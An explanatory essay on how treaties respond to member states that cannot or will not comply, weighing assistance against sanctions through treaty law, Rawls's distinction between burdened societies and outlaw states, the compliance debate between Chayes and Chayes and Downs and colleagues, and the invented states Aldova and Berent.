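# How international agreements should treat states that fail to comply: assistance versus sanctions

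## What can an agreement do when a member state fails to comply?

A state fails to comply with an international agreement when its conduct falls short of what the agreement requires, whatever the cause. Some states lack the money, skills, institutions or control over their own territory that compliance needs, while others could comply and choose not to. Lawyers, political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the other members should help states that cannot comply and penalise those that will not, and about how to tell them apart when an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it lacks the means. This problem has long arisen in treaties on pollution, trade and weapons, and it arises again in proposals for agreements on advanced AI. None of these proposals is yet in force as a binding limit on the development of the most capable systems.

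Two invented states, Aldova and Berent, have joined a treaty that gives its members five years to stop their factories using a toxic solvent. After five years, factories in both countries are still using it. Aldova passed the necessary law in the second year, but it has only a handful of inspectors and no laboratory, and the replacement machinery costs more than its factories can borrow. Berent has the laboratories and the money. Its factories earn well from exports now that competitors elsewhere have paid to convert, and its government would rather leave them alone.

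If the other members ban imports of goods made with the solvent, Berent's manufacturers lose the profit that made delay attractive, and conversion starts to look cheap. But Aldova's factories lose income they might have used to buy the new machines. If the members instead offer a grant for new machinery, Aldova converts, but Berent collects money for a conversion it could have paid for itself and may still not carry out.

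### Compliance, and whether it works

A treaty is a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties in effect at about 3,000 among several states and 27,000 between two. Compliance is conduct that meets a treaty's requirements, and verification is checking, by inspection, data or intelligence, whether a state has complied. Assistance means money, technology, training, advice or extra time that helps a state comply. A sanction is a penalty that other members impose for non-compliance, from the loss of a vote to a trade embargo.

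A treaty can also fail even when its members fully comply. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the example of the 1946 international whaling convention. On their account, every member stayed within the catch quotas, yet whale numbers collapsed because those quotas allowed too much hunting. Compliance is therefore different from effectiveness, which is whether a treaty solves the problem it addresses. Chayes and Chayes still think compliance is a fair first approximation of effectiveness.

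Cheating turns out to explain part of the collapse in their example. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet Illegal Whaling* found that the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, reported 185,778 whales from forty years of Antarctic whaling but killed at least 338,336. Ivashchenko traces the secret catches, which ran from 1948 into the 1970s, to annual production targets that the fleets had to meet or exceed. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets for most of that time and worked mainly to help them reach the targets. Illegal catches continued after 1972 even with international observers aboard. The distinction still holds, because if the quotas were too high, perfect compliance would not have saved the whales either. But how far a good compliance record can be trusted depends on how well it was verified.

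### What the other members may do

No police force enforces treaties. According to Simmons, the dominant view in international relations is that an agreement that no third party can enforce has to be self-enforcing. On this view, each state complies as long as it gains more from the agreement continuing than from ending it, and the other states enforce it by cutting off those future gains. General international law sets default rules for how they may do so, with one body of rules on the treaty itself and another on the responsibility of a state that does wrong.

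The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 covers the treaty itself. Under its Article 60, other states may suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured one may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many members the options are these:

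- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the defaulting state or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any party may suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party. A disarmament treaty is the natural case, since one hidden arsenal can make everybody else's restraint dangerous.

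A state that wants to use these rights must notify the other parties and give reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. During a suspension, the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. The definition of material breach does not depend on motive, so Aldova and Berent have committed the same breach if the solvent deadline is essential to the treaty's purpose.

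Suspension works badly for many of the treaties where non-compliance matters most. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, points out that responding to a breach in kind is self-defeating when the treaty protects something all its members share. If the other members go back to the solvent because Berent never gave it up, more solvent ends up in the rivers. Expulsion has a similar defect, because it frees the expelled state from its obligations under the treaty. The threat of expulsion can deter breaches where membership itself is valuable, as in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where an expelled state would lose its trade privileges.

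States may also respond outside the treaty that a member has broken. The mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as stopping voluntary aid. A countermeasure is a stronger response. The injured state temporarily stops meeting a legal obligation to the wrongdoer, for instance by freezing its assets or suspending a trade agreement, which is lawful only because of the earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works on codifying international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not use force or override fundamental human rights. It should choose measures that it can reverse, and it must stop once the other state has met its obligations. If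 the alleged breach turns out not to be one, the countermeasure is itself unlawful.

The effects of a countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary later refused to finish its part. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary was in breach, but also that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the river on its own, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. The only permitted aim of a countermeasure is to induce the other state to stop the breach and repair the damage, so a state may not use one as punishment.

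The Commission's articles do not generally exempt a state just because it is poor, so an injured neighbour could in principle take countermeasures against Aldova. But if Aldova cannot convert its factories, countermeasures cannot induce it to comply, and it is hard to see what they could be except punishment, which the limit on their purpose rules out. If the government could find the money by cutting something else, countermeasures could still induce it to comply.

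### Why poverty is rarely an excuse

A state's reasons for breaking an obligation also do not normally matter under the law of state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it. Intention and fault matter only where the obligation makes them relevant. A state in Aldova's position is therefore as fully in breach as Berent, and can avoid responsibility only if one of a short list of excuses applies.

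Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention allow a state to leave or suspend a treaty under certain conditions. Under Article 61, a state may plead impossibility if an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared, as when a river that two states agreed to share dries up. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. Delegates at the conference that drafted the Convention considered extending this article to states whose serious financial difficulties keep them from making certain payments, but decided against it. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what remains to be done under the treaty. Aldova's poverty would not qualify, because it was already poor when it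 signed and everyone knew it.

The other two excuses, force majeure and necessity, leave the treaty in force and excuse the breach for as long as the circumstances last. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. The Commission's commentary expressly excludes political or economic crises that only make performance harder. Losing part of a state's territory to an insurrection can qualify, because it may make it materially impossible for the government to carry out its obligations there. The excuse still fails if the government caused the situation by its own conduct or had accepted the risk.

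Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, and the state must not have contributed substantially to the situation. Hungary pleaded necessity over the Danube dams and lost, partly because it had helped to create the situation. A plea of financial hardship also failed in 1912, when the Ottoman Empire blamed its desperate finances for its late payment of a debt to Russia. The arbitral tribunal accepted that a state need not ruin itself to meet an obligation, but found that paying six million francs would hardly have endangered the empire's existence.

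These excuses fit sudden disasters that come from outside. A shortage of inspectors is usually partial and years old, and it reflects, at least in part, the government's spending choices. Drafters had reason to keep the excuses narrow, since a rule that excused any state short of funds would excuse many states, including some that falsely claimed a shortage.

States can allow for incapacity earlier, when they write the obligation. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), on the International Court of Justice's climate change opinion, explains that due diligence is the standard of conduct for many climate duties. Under such a duty, a state must make a proper effort with the means reasonably available to it but need not guarantee a result, so a poor state that has made that effort is not in breach. However, this makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors can establish whether a factory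 still uses a solvent much more easily than whether a government has tried hard enough to stop it.

### Why treaties set up their own compliance bodies

General international law thus treats states that cannot comply almost the same as those that will not when deciding whether there has been a breach. It excuses few of those that cannot, and leaves the response to whichever state feels injured and strong enough to act. Yang observes that only powerful states can make effective use of reprisals, such as freezing assets, because weaker ones have to fear retaliation. When the harm affects every state, there may be no specially injured state, and the Commission's articles leave open whether other states may take countermeasures in the common interest. Any state that acts carries the whole burden of enforcement but shares the benefit with all the others, so each would prefer that another state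 act. There were a number of significant breaches of the convention on trade in endangered species in its first thirty years, and according to Yang no party ever took one to formal adjudication.

A treaty's own provisions take precedence over both bodies of law. Many treaties create a compliance body, a committee or council that reviews cases of non-compliance on behalf of all the members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a well-known example. A compliance body can hear a government's explanation before it decides anything, and it can recommend help as well as penalties, neither of which Article 60 provides for. A treaty can also require collective approval for retaliation, as the WTO does when a member wants to suspend trade concessions.

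### Matching the response to the cause

A compliance body that has both assistance and sanctions at its disposal can combine them with the two causes of failure in four ways.

| | Assistance | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Unable state** | Supplies the missing means, so that compliance becomes possible | Adds a cost that the state cannot escape by complying |
| **Unwilling state** | Pays for what the state could already afford | Makes compliance the cheaper course, if the cost exceeds the gain from the breach |

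Even a response that matches the problem can fail if it is too small. A grant that buys only half the machines leaves half the factories unchanged, and a fine smaller than Berent's export profits still leaves Berent better off if it carries on as before.

Punishing a state that is unable to comply takes away some of the resources it needs to do so, and the loss may fall on people who had no say in the matter. Many would call that unjust, including the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished "burdened societies", which better-off peoples have a duty to help, from "outlaw states". Expecting a penalty for admitting failure also gives a government a reason to falsify its own reports, which verification often relies on, or to leave the treaty, after which it owes the other members no reports or reductions.

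Subsidising an unwilling state such as Berent does harm that outweighs the money spent. Berent continues to profit from its breach while members negotiate the grant and wait for results. States that paid for their own conversion see Berent rewarded for not doing so. Once claiming incapacity brings in funds, other governments that could comply have a reason to make the same claim, which leaves less money for Aldova and makes its own claim harder to believe.

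## Are states that cannot comply owed something different from states that refuse?

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued that a reasonably just democracy owes something different to burdened societies, which cannot comply, than to outlaw states, which refuse to. His distinction applies to whole societies, and he says little about treaties, so his argument does not carry over directly to a state that misses a deadline. But a compliance body that gives one member a grant and another a penalty for the same breach has to justify the difference, and Rawls's distinction is an obvious place to look for a justification.

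### Five kinds of society

Rawls starts with ideal theory, which assumes that everyone follows the rules and that conditions are good enough for them to do so. He imagines representatives of liberal societies meeting to choose rules, each without knowing their own society's size, wealth or strength. Since none of them can favour their own society, Rawls thinks they would choose fair rules. He proposes eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. These include keeping treaties, respecting other peoples' independence, honouring human rights and going to war only in self-defence. Peoples must also assist other peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

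He writes of "peoples" because he associates the word "states" with the pursuit of power and wealth. A people, as he uses the term, keeps to fair terms even when it could profit by breaking them. He then sorts societies into five kinds:

- Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies.
- Decent peoples are not liberal democracies, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult the various groups in society before making political decisions.
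- Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable law between peoples.
- Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, the skills and often the resources to become liberal or decent.
- Benevolent absolutisms are peaceful and respect human rights, but they give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

Rawls's nonideal theory covers how liberal and decent peoples, which he calls "well-ordered", should treat all other societies. One part deals with noncompliance by outlaw states. These are mainly regimes that think their own interests are reason enough for war, though Rawls also includes states that threaten nobody abroad but violate the rights of minorities at home as a matter of policy. The other part deals with burdened societies, which face unfavourable conditions.

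Both parts have the same long-term goal, that every society should become well-ordered and follow the same principles, but the means differ. Maffettone (2017), in *Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, sees the difference between being unwilling and being unable as the justification for the different means. Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, reads Rawls the same way.

### What peoples owe to burdened societies

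Rawls calls what well-ordered peoples owe to burdened societies the duty of assistance, and he gives three guidelines for carrying it out.

One of Rawls's guidelines for assistance is that a well-ordered society need not be rich. Some well-ordered peoples are poor, and a society can be burdened without being poor. Rawls compares assistance with the saving that each generation owes the next, which may stop once there is enough to establish and preserve just institutions. Assistance likewise aims to establish such institutions, not to reduce differences in wealth.

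Rawls also argues that political culture matters most, and that outsiders have no easy way to change it. He conjectures that almost any society has enough resources to be well-ordered if its people organise and govern it sensibly. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. Sen found that in each case there was enough food to prevent famine if the government had taken care to distribute it. Rawls infers that money is often essential but never enough on its own. In his view, donors may give advice and make their help conditional on respect for human rights, including those of women, but they may not use force.

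The remaining guideline is that assistance should aim to enable a burdened society to run its own affairs. Donors should therefore avoid paternalism, and their duty ends once the society can manage, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls defends this cut-off with an example of two liberal or decent countries that start out equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because both peoples were free to choose and responsible for what they chose.

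He admits that people may disagree about when a society reaches the cut-off. *Duties to Burdened Societies*, a Durham University thesis, examines that question among others and concludes that the duty is more demanding than its defenders assume.

### What peoples may do to outlaw states

Rawls puts self-defence first. He then suggests that well-ordered peoples form a common forum, within the United Nations or in separate alliances, where they can publicise what oppressive and expansionist regimes do. He thinks even these regimes are not entirely indifferent to criticism, but doubts that criticism alone will change them. The next steps are to refuse them economic and other assistance and to exclude them from mutually beneficial cooperative arrangements. Rawls leaves the choice among these steps to political judgement about their likely effects.

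Rawls permits force in self-defence and, in grave cases, to protect human rights. To illustrate the second, he imagines a society resembling the Aztecs, which threatens no law-abiding neighbour but enslaves its lower class and keeps some of the young for human sacrifice. Other peoples should first try to persuade this society that it would benefit from a system of cooperation but cannot join one while it continues these practices. If the offences are egregious and the society does not respond to sanctions, he would accept intervention.

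Those fighting a war against an outlaw state must still aim at a just and lasting peace, respect the human rights of the other side as far as possible, and distinguish the leaders, who are responsible for the war, from ordinary soldiers and civilians, who are not. Rawls allows one exception to these limits, for a "supreme emergency". He thinks Britain's bombing of German cities was arguably justifiable while Britain stood alone against Nazi Germany, but that the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 clearly came too late. He also thinks the United States never had such an excuse for bombing Japanese cities.

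Economic sanctions also harm people who did not choose their government's policy. Rawls does not work out how the line between leaders and civilians should apply to sanctions, which makes his theory awkward to use for treaties, where economic measures are much more common than war. Shue (2002), in *Rawls and the Outlaws*, objects more broadly that Rawls gives principles for cooperation only among peoples, and offers only principles of just war for relations between peoples and outlaw states, which are presumably numerous. This is a little harsh, since Rawls also discusses criticism and exclusion, but he does so in about a page and does not explain how a government should trade or negotiate with an outlaw state in the meantime.

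Rawls's explanation of why outlaw states behave as they do also complicates the contrast with burdened societies. His examples are early modern Spain, France and the Habsburgs, and more recently Germany, all of which tried to dominate Europe. He locates their fault in their political traditions, their institutions of law, property and class, and their underlying culture. He thinks burdened societies need to change much the same things. If culture explains both failures, it is less obvious why only one counts as a refusal. I think the answer has to be partly about danger. Rawls says that everyone is safer if outlaw states change or are made to change, which is a reason to coerce them regardless of how they became outlaws.

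### Whole societies and single obligations

Rawls sorts societies by their institutions and conduct as a whole, whereas a compliance body judges whether a state has met one obligation, so the two judgements can easily differ.

Berent, the invented state that could afford to stop using the solvent and did not, might be a model democracy. In Rawls's terms, it would then be a liberal people that has broken its duty to keep treaties. It is unwilling to meet this obligation, but calling it an outlaw state for that reason would be absurd.

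Aldova, which lacks inspectors and money, might be well-ordered too. Maffettone stresses that "burdened" does not mean "poor", and if Aldova already has decent institutions, it is past the cut-off for the duty of assistance. Rawls leaves room for other kinds of help among well-ordered peoples, such as loans from a cooperative bank and provisions for famine and drought, but a grant for Aldova's new machines would have to rest mainly on what the members had agreed. Conversely, a burdened society may easily comply with a ban on importing a weapon it has never owned, yet be unable to inspect its factories.

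Huseby points out that benevolent absolutisms fit neither of Rawls's responses, assistance and sanctions. They are able to become well-ordered, so they need no assistance, and they respect human rights and keep the peace, so other peoples may not impose sanctions on them. Huseby proposes counting a meaningful political role as a human right, which would allow sanctions. He also argues that a benevolent absolutism can sign and honour treaties. A compliance body for a solvent treaty can therefore ignore the regime's unwillingness to share power, which the treaty does not cover.

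Rawls's reason for treating inability differently from refusal still holds when applied to one obligation at a time. This is a more modest claim than his, and a treaty can use it without ranking its members' constitutions.

### A society that is both burdened and aggressive

Rawls defines burdened societies as non-aggressive, so a state that attacks its neighbours is an outlaw however weak its institutions are. But real states can be both aggressive and institutionally weak. If other peoples refuse to assist such a state because of its aggression, it will still lack trained officials and working courts when the aggression stops. Rawls says that a defeated enemy must eventually have a well-ordered government of its own, so the duty of assistance would presumably apply at that point.

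Maffettone finds a related oddity in the treatment of human rights. Peoples may intervene by force against an outlaw state that gravely violates human rights, but not in a burdened society that fails to secure them. If peoples owe a burdened society only advice, its citizens may end up less protected than those of an outlaw state.

When a government refuses to meet some obligations and cannot meet others, it helps to judge each obligation separately. Treaty members could penalise a government for an attack and still pay to secure a dangerous laboratory that it cannot guard. They would have to check that the help did not free up money or equipment for another attack. That may be difficult, and in some cases the difficulty would be a good reason to give no help.

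### When rulers cause the inability

Suppose that Aldova once had a laboratory, and that its president closed it to pay for a palace. Under international law, Aldova could not plead necessity, because it helped to bring about its own predicament. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to Hungary in the dispute over the Danube dams.

Rawls makes no such exception to the duty of assistance. His discussion of burdened societies includes governments that let people starve, and he blames those governments. He also writes that injustice "cannot excuse itself by pleading lack of natural resources". He seems to think that bad rulers have no excuse, but that their societies still have a claim to help. This is compatible with the legal rule, because whether a state is responsible for a breach is a separate question from what would end it.

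Some of Rawls's defenders limit the duty of assistance more than he does. The philosopher David Reidy justifies it as a kind of mutual insurance that peoples would rationally take out in case they became burdened. This insurance would exclude societies where there is clear and compelling historical evidence that they are responsible for their own burdens. Kamminga (2018), in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance*, objects that this exclusion contradicts Rawls, for whom the duty also covers self-caused burdens. Rawls's text seems to support Kamminga's reading.

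There is also a good moral argument against the exclusion. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, notes that the people who suffer from a society's bad decisions are often not the people who made them. They may belong to a later generation or have had no say in politics, and even a reasonable decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Domestic institutions such as bankruptcy law soften the effects even of people's own mistakes. Pogge sees no reason why international institutions should not do something similar, as long as they take account of how much it actually encourages carelessness.

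The argument for helping Aldova is strongest if it is a dictatorship, since its citizens chose neither the president nor the palace, and weaker if they voted for both. Either way, a president who expects foreigners to replace the laboratory has less reason to keep it open. Donors can reduce this problem by paying for equipment directly instead of giving cash to the treasury, but the president still ends up with both a palace and a laboratory.

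### When well-ordered peoples break the rules

Rawls discusses misconduct by democracies, though critics sometimes write as if he had overlooked it. He says that the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and he blames a government acting for monopolistic and oligarchic interests without the public's knowledge. When democracies behave like this, he expects to find failures in the institutions that are supposed to support them, such as fair elections and public information.

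Rawls is less clear about what follows. In the main text he writes that a society that goes to war for wealth or power becomes an outlaw state. In a footnote on the same page, he says that when so-called liberal societies do this, it only shows that they may act wrongly. He calls the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a very grave wrong, but still describes the United States as a liberal democratic people. He therefore condemns single acts without reclassifying the society that committed them, but he does not explain how other peoples should respond to such acts.

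Kamminga points out that Rawls gives duties to "relatively well-ordered" peoples but never explains how well-ordered a people must be to have them. Kamminga cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a reason to doubt whether the United States qualifies, and reports Pogge's argument that rich Western countries may be outlaws because they violate the human rights of the global poor. If few real states are peoples in Rawls's sense, few have a duty to assist anyone. A rich state could even escape the duty by behaving so badly that it no longer counts as a people.

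A broad definition of "outlaw" makes the difficulty worse. *Outlaw states* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon on Rawls, includes the duty of non-intervention among the principles that outlaw states fail to comply with. The American operations that Rawls lists appear to break that duty. The label then either covers some of the world's most powerful democracies or exempts them for reasons that other states will find hard to accept. A compliance body can avoid this choice by finding that a member broke a particular rule and responding to that breach.

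### Who may call a state an outlaw?

Rawls gives this authority to well-ordered peoples, acting together where they can. He describes a forum where they can express their common opinion, but no court and no procedure for an accused state to answer the charge. He replies to the objection that his principles are merely Western by saying that they require of each society only what it could reasonably accept as an equal of the others.

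Pogge points out that outlaw states, burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms have no representatives in Rawls's imagined meeting that chooses the principles. The societies most likely to face pressure under the rules therefore have no part in writing them. Rawls could reasonably say that aggressors should not have a veto over the rules against aggression, but excluding burdened societies seems harder to justify because they threaten nobody.

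In practice, anyone can use the term "outlaw state". *Japan's China engagement conundrum*, a 2020 opinion piece in The Japan Times, used Rawls's categories to discuss how Japan should deal with China. It described outlaw states as willing to use military aggression and as using other kinds of influence that violate sovereignty. A commentator is free to argue this way, but a government that did so would be acting as both accuser and judge, often against a rival.

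An accuser's own record also matters, though Rawls does not require it to be spotless. He says of responsibility for war that some hands are dirtier than others, and that a people with somewhat dirty hands may still defend itself. By the same reasoning, a state that has committed a minor breach could still complain about another state's serious one.

Treaty members have a stronger claim to judge an accused state than Rawls's peoples do, because that state has ratified the rules and perhaps also the procedure for judging breaches. Without its consent, they would have to argue for their standing to judge it. That standing extends only to what the state agreed to, and it is weaker if the state had little real choice about signing.

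### Is there a duty to assist at all?

Pogge objects that Rawls counts the wrong interests. Rawls considers only the interests of individual persons in his theory of justice within a society, but only the interests of peoples in his international theory, chiefly their interest in remaining independent and well-ordered. A person's interest in escaping severe poverty therefore has no weight of its own in the international theory, and Pogge finds no good reason for the change. Rawls replies that peoples can have a common law only if they respect one another as self-governing equals, and that his concern is with the justice of societies. In practice, someone who counts the interests of persons will judge a sanction by its effects on the people living under it, whether or not it makes their government comply.

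Pogge thinks the most important difference between Rawls's domestic and international theories is that the domestic theory gives citizens a standard for judging and reforming their institutions as circumstances change, while the international theory gives peoples only fixed rules of conduct. In Pogge's view, this leaves the design of the world economy to bargaining among states.

Pogge also disagrees with Rawls about why some states cannot comply. He accuses Rawls of usually assuming that national poverty has purely domestic causes, and of basing this on the fact that some poor countries have done much better than others. Pogge replies that his own students' results vary widely too, which does not show that the quality of his teaching has no effect on how much they learn. He argues that rich countries used their bargaining power to shape world trade rules in their own favour, and that they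 encouraged corruption by letting companies deduct bribes to foreign officials from their taxes. If he is right, some apparent assistance to poor countries is closer to repairing damage that rich countries helped cause.

Maffettone replies that Rawls needs a much weaker claim, that a society's initial resources do not determine whether it can become well-ordered. Rawls makes this claim about a world where most societies already follow the principles. This answers the charge that Rawls's theory depends on bad economics. It does less to settle what rich countries owe now, because Maffettone accepts that wars of aggression and colonisation can shift responsibility to outsiders in the actual world.

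Kamminga doubts that the duty follows from Rawls's theory in the first place. In a 1993 essay, Rawls listed only seven principles and discussed assistance separately. He added it as the eighth in 1999, and Kamminga thinks none of the available arguments supports it:

- The comparison with saving for later generations is strained, because those generations belong to the same people, whereas burdened societies are strangers.
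- Mutual insurance gives well-ordered peoples a reason to help one another in a crisis. As Pogge also argues, it gives them no obvious reason to help societies that have never been well-ordered.
- Compensation for colonialism would be owed only for particular wrongs, and only as far as someone could measure the harm. Once a former colonial power had paid, it would owe nothing more, even if the recipient were still burdened.

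Kamminga concludes that Rawls's theory does not support a general duty to assist, although peoples have a right to assist and may owe compensation in particular cases.

The remaining defence is that assistance makes the world more stable. Rawls expects well-ordered peoples to be moved at first by self-interest, because well-ordered neighbours are peaceful, and to come to care about one another as they cooperate. Huseby likewise takes lasting peace and stability to be the overall purpose of bringing more societies into the group of well-ordered peoples. Kamminga cites the philosopher Charles Beitz's reply that burdened societies do not pose a very serious threat. The reply has some force, since Rawls defines burdened societies as non-aggressive, so the argument from peace is weakest in the cases where the duty to assist applies.

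This reply fails for the harms that many treaties address. Aldova's solvent pollutes a shared river even if Aldova is peaceful, and the states downstream benefit when the pollution stops. They therefore have a reason to pay for Aldova's machines even if Kamminga is right that they have no general duty of assistance. But self-interest gives donors a reason to help only as far as they benefit, and it may lead them to help the country with the most pollution rather than the one in greatest need.

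Maffettone thinks that the duty is real but that Rawls made it too demanding. Transforming another society's political culture would take a great deal of money, knowledge that nobody has, and deep interference in that society's affairs. The society might not want help, since it may not see its lack of good institutions as a problem. Advice alone would be easier to give but would probably achieve little. Maffettone proposes that well-ordered peoples first secure basic human rights, if necessary without the society's approval, and then use incentives to encourage further reform.

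A treaty usually requires much less. Aldova needs inspectors, a laboratory and machines, and it has already accepted the goal by ratifying. The other members can also promise this help in the treaty. They would then owe it under the ordinary duty to keep agreements, whether or not Rawls could derive a duty of assistance, and a rich member that withheld its share would also be failing to comply.

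## Is most non-compliance a matter of inability or of choice?

The right balance between assistance and sanctions depends partly on how many of the states that break an agreement resemble Aldova and how many resemble Berent. Scholars disagree about this. The managerial school, whose view Chayes and Chayes set out in 1993, thinks that most non-compliance is not deliberate and that dialogue, transparency and assistance are the best response. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) for the enforcement school, which thinks that a demanding agreement will hold only if states lose more than they gain by breaking it.

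### The assumption that states tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes explicitly assume that states tend to keep their treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every nation meets nearly all its obligations nearly all the time, but Chayes and Chayes know of nobody who has produced evidence for this and doubt that anybody could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. The rival claim, that states keep their promises only when it suits them, is no easier to test, because an observer can describe almost any decision afterwards as having served the state's interests.

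They therefore choose the assumption they find more useful for improving compliance, and explain why it is plausible. Governments have little time for analysis, so once a treaty is in force, officials tend to follow it by routine unless something makes them reconsider. No state has to sign a treaty against its interests, and years of negotiation let governments shape the terms and sometimes change their minds about what their interests are. A treaty also changes how other states react. Without the American-Soviet treaty that limited missile defences, a new Soviet defence system would have worried American planners, who would have built something in response. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for years.

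These are good reasons to think that most governments mean to comply when they sign. They are less useful for understanding the governments that later fall short, about which there is little evidence. Chayes and Chayes write that "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" suggests that wilful breaches are infrequent. They allow for exceptions, such as governments that join human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out.

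### Three causes that double as defences

Chayes and Chayes propose three causes, other than deliberate choice, that could explain most failures to comply: ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes.

Treaty language is often ambiguous because negotiators cannot foresee every case and sometimes cover up a disagreement with a phrase each side can read in its own way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty before the WTO, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. The United States had imposed no quota, though the producers might well have expected one if they refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether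 this broke GATT's rules.

Whether a state has the capacity to comply depends on what it has promised. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is much harder, because the government has to pass laws and regulations and make private companies and drivers obey them to reduce the gas coming from power stations and cars. Even rich states struggle with obligations that depend on how private companies and individuals behave. International inspectors in Iraq found that the country's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had as much will and ability as any state to control such exports.

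The remaining cause is the time it takes to comply. An economy takes years to adjust to a new rule, so a state that is making steady progress may appear to be in breach at any single moment. Treaties often allow for this. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave themselves seven years to make the cuts in their Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes also treat these causes as defences. A state accused of a breach can plead one of them, and if it is acting in good faith and the other members accept the plea, its conduct is not strictly a violation. This is more generous than the law of state responsibility, which rarely excuses a breach because of a shortage of money or inspectors, but Chayes and Chayes are mainly describing diplomacy, where few such charges reach a court. Aldova could plead incapacity, and Berent could argue that the treaty never defined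 "using" a solvent. The other members would have to judge whether each was sincere.

### How much non-compliance is acceptable?

Drivers on American interstate highways go perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit on average, and the police seldom stop anyone within that margin. Chayes and Chayes think that treaty members are in much the same position as the police and have to keep non-compliance within acceptable bounds, which vary with the treaty, the type of breach and the period. They argue that members must decide politically how much to spend on enforcement, because nobody can measure what more enforcement would cost or what the extra compliance would be worth. Members therefore can't follow the advice an economist might give, which is to increase spending until the two amounts are equal.

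Members tend to become stricter when a breach could destroy the whole arrangement. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade to save the African elephant. Any party could lawfully have opted out, but the ban would have had little effect if Japan, a major importer, had done so. Japan accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and there was talk of refusing Japan's offer to host the next conference.

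Chayes and Chayes base their remedies on their three causes of non-compliance. Better procedures for settling disputes address ambiguity, and technical and financial assistance addresses a lack of capacity. Transparency makes it more likely that national policy will move towards the agreed standard over time. They see all of these as parts of one process of persuasion, which they call "jawboning". A state under suspicion has to explain itself to the other members, who can help if the explanation holds up. Otherwise they can reject it and examine the next one, until the state must either comply or openly defy the treaty.

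Their main example is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. During those years, the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty.

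This process is a sensible way to tell unable states from unwilling ones, since nobody has to know at the start which is which. However, it is slow, and the successes that Chayes and Chayes describe involved pressure as well as argument. The United States had made further arms control depend on the removal of the radar. Japan faced possible trade sanctions over ivory, and it joined a temporary moratorium on whaling only after the United States threatened sanctions again.

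Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for egregious cases. They object that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and that unilateral sanctions look illegitimate because only major powers can impose them. Yang quotes a later book in which they went further and called the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

### The orchestra that plays easy music

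Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply and that enforcement has played little part in most agreements. But they deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary, and they use a story about school music to explain why.

A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. She has overlooked that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, and now play Haydn where they might once have tried Mahler.

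A government that expects others to break a demanding treaty, and sees no prospect of punishing them, is unlikely to spend years negotiating it. It will sign something easier or nothing at all. Existing treaties are therefore not a fair sample of possible treaties. Because of this selection bias, a good record of compliance with them does not show how states would behave under harder ones.

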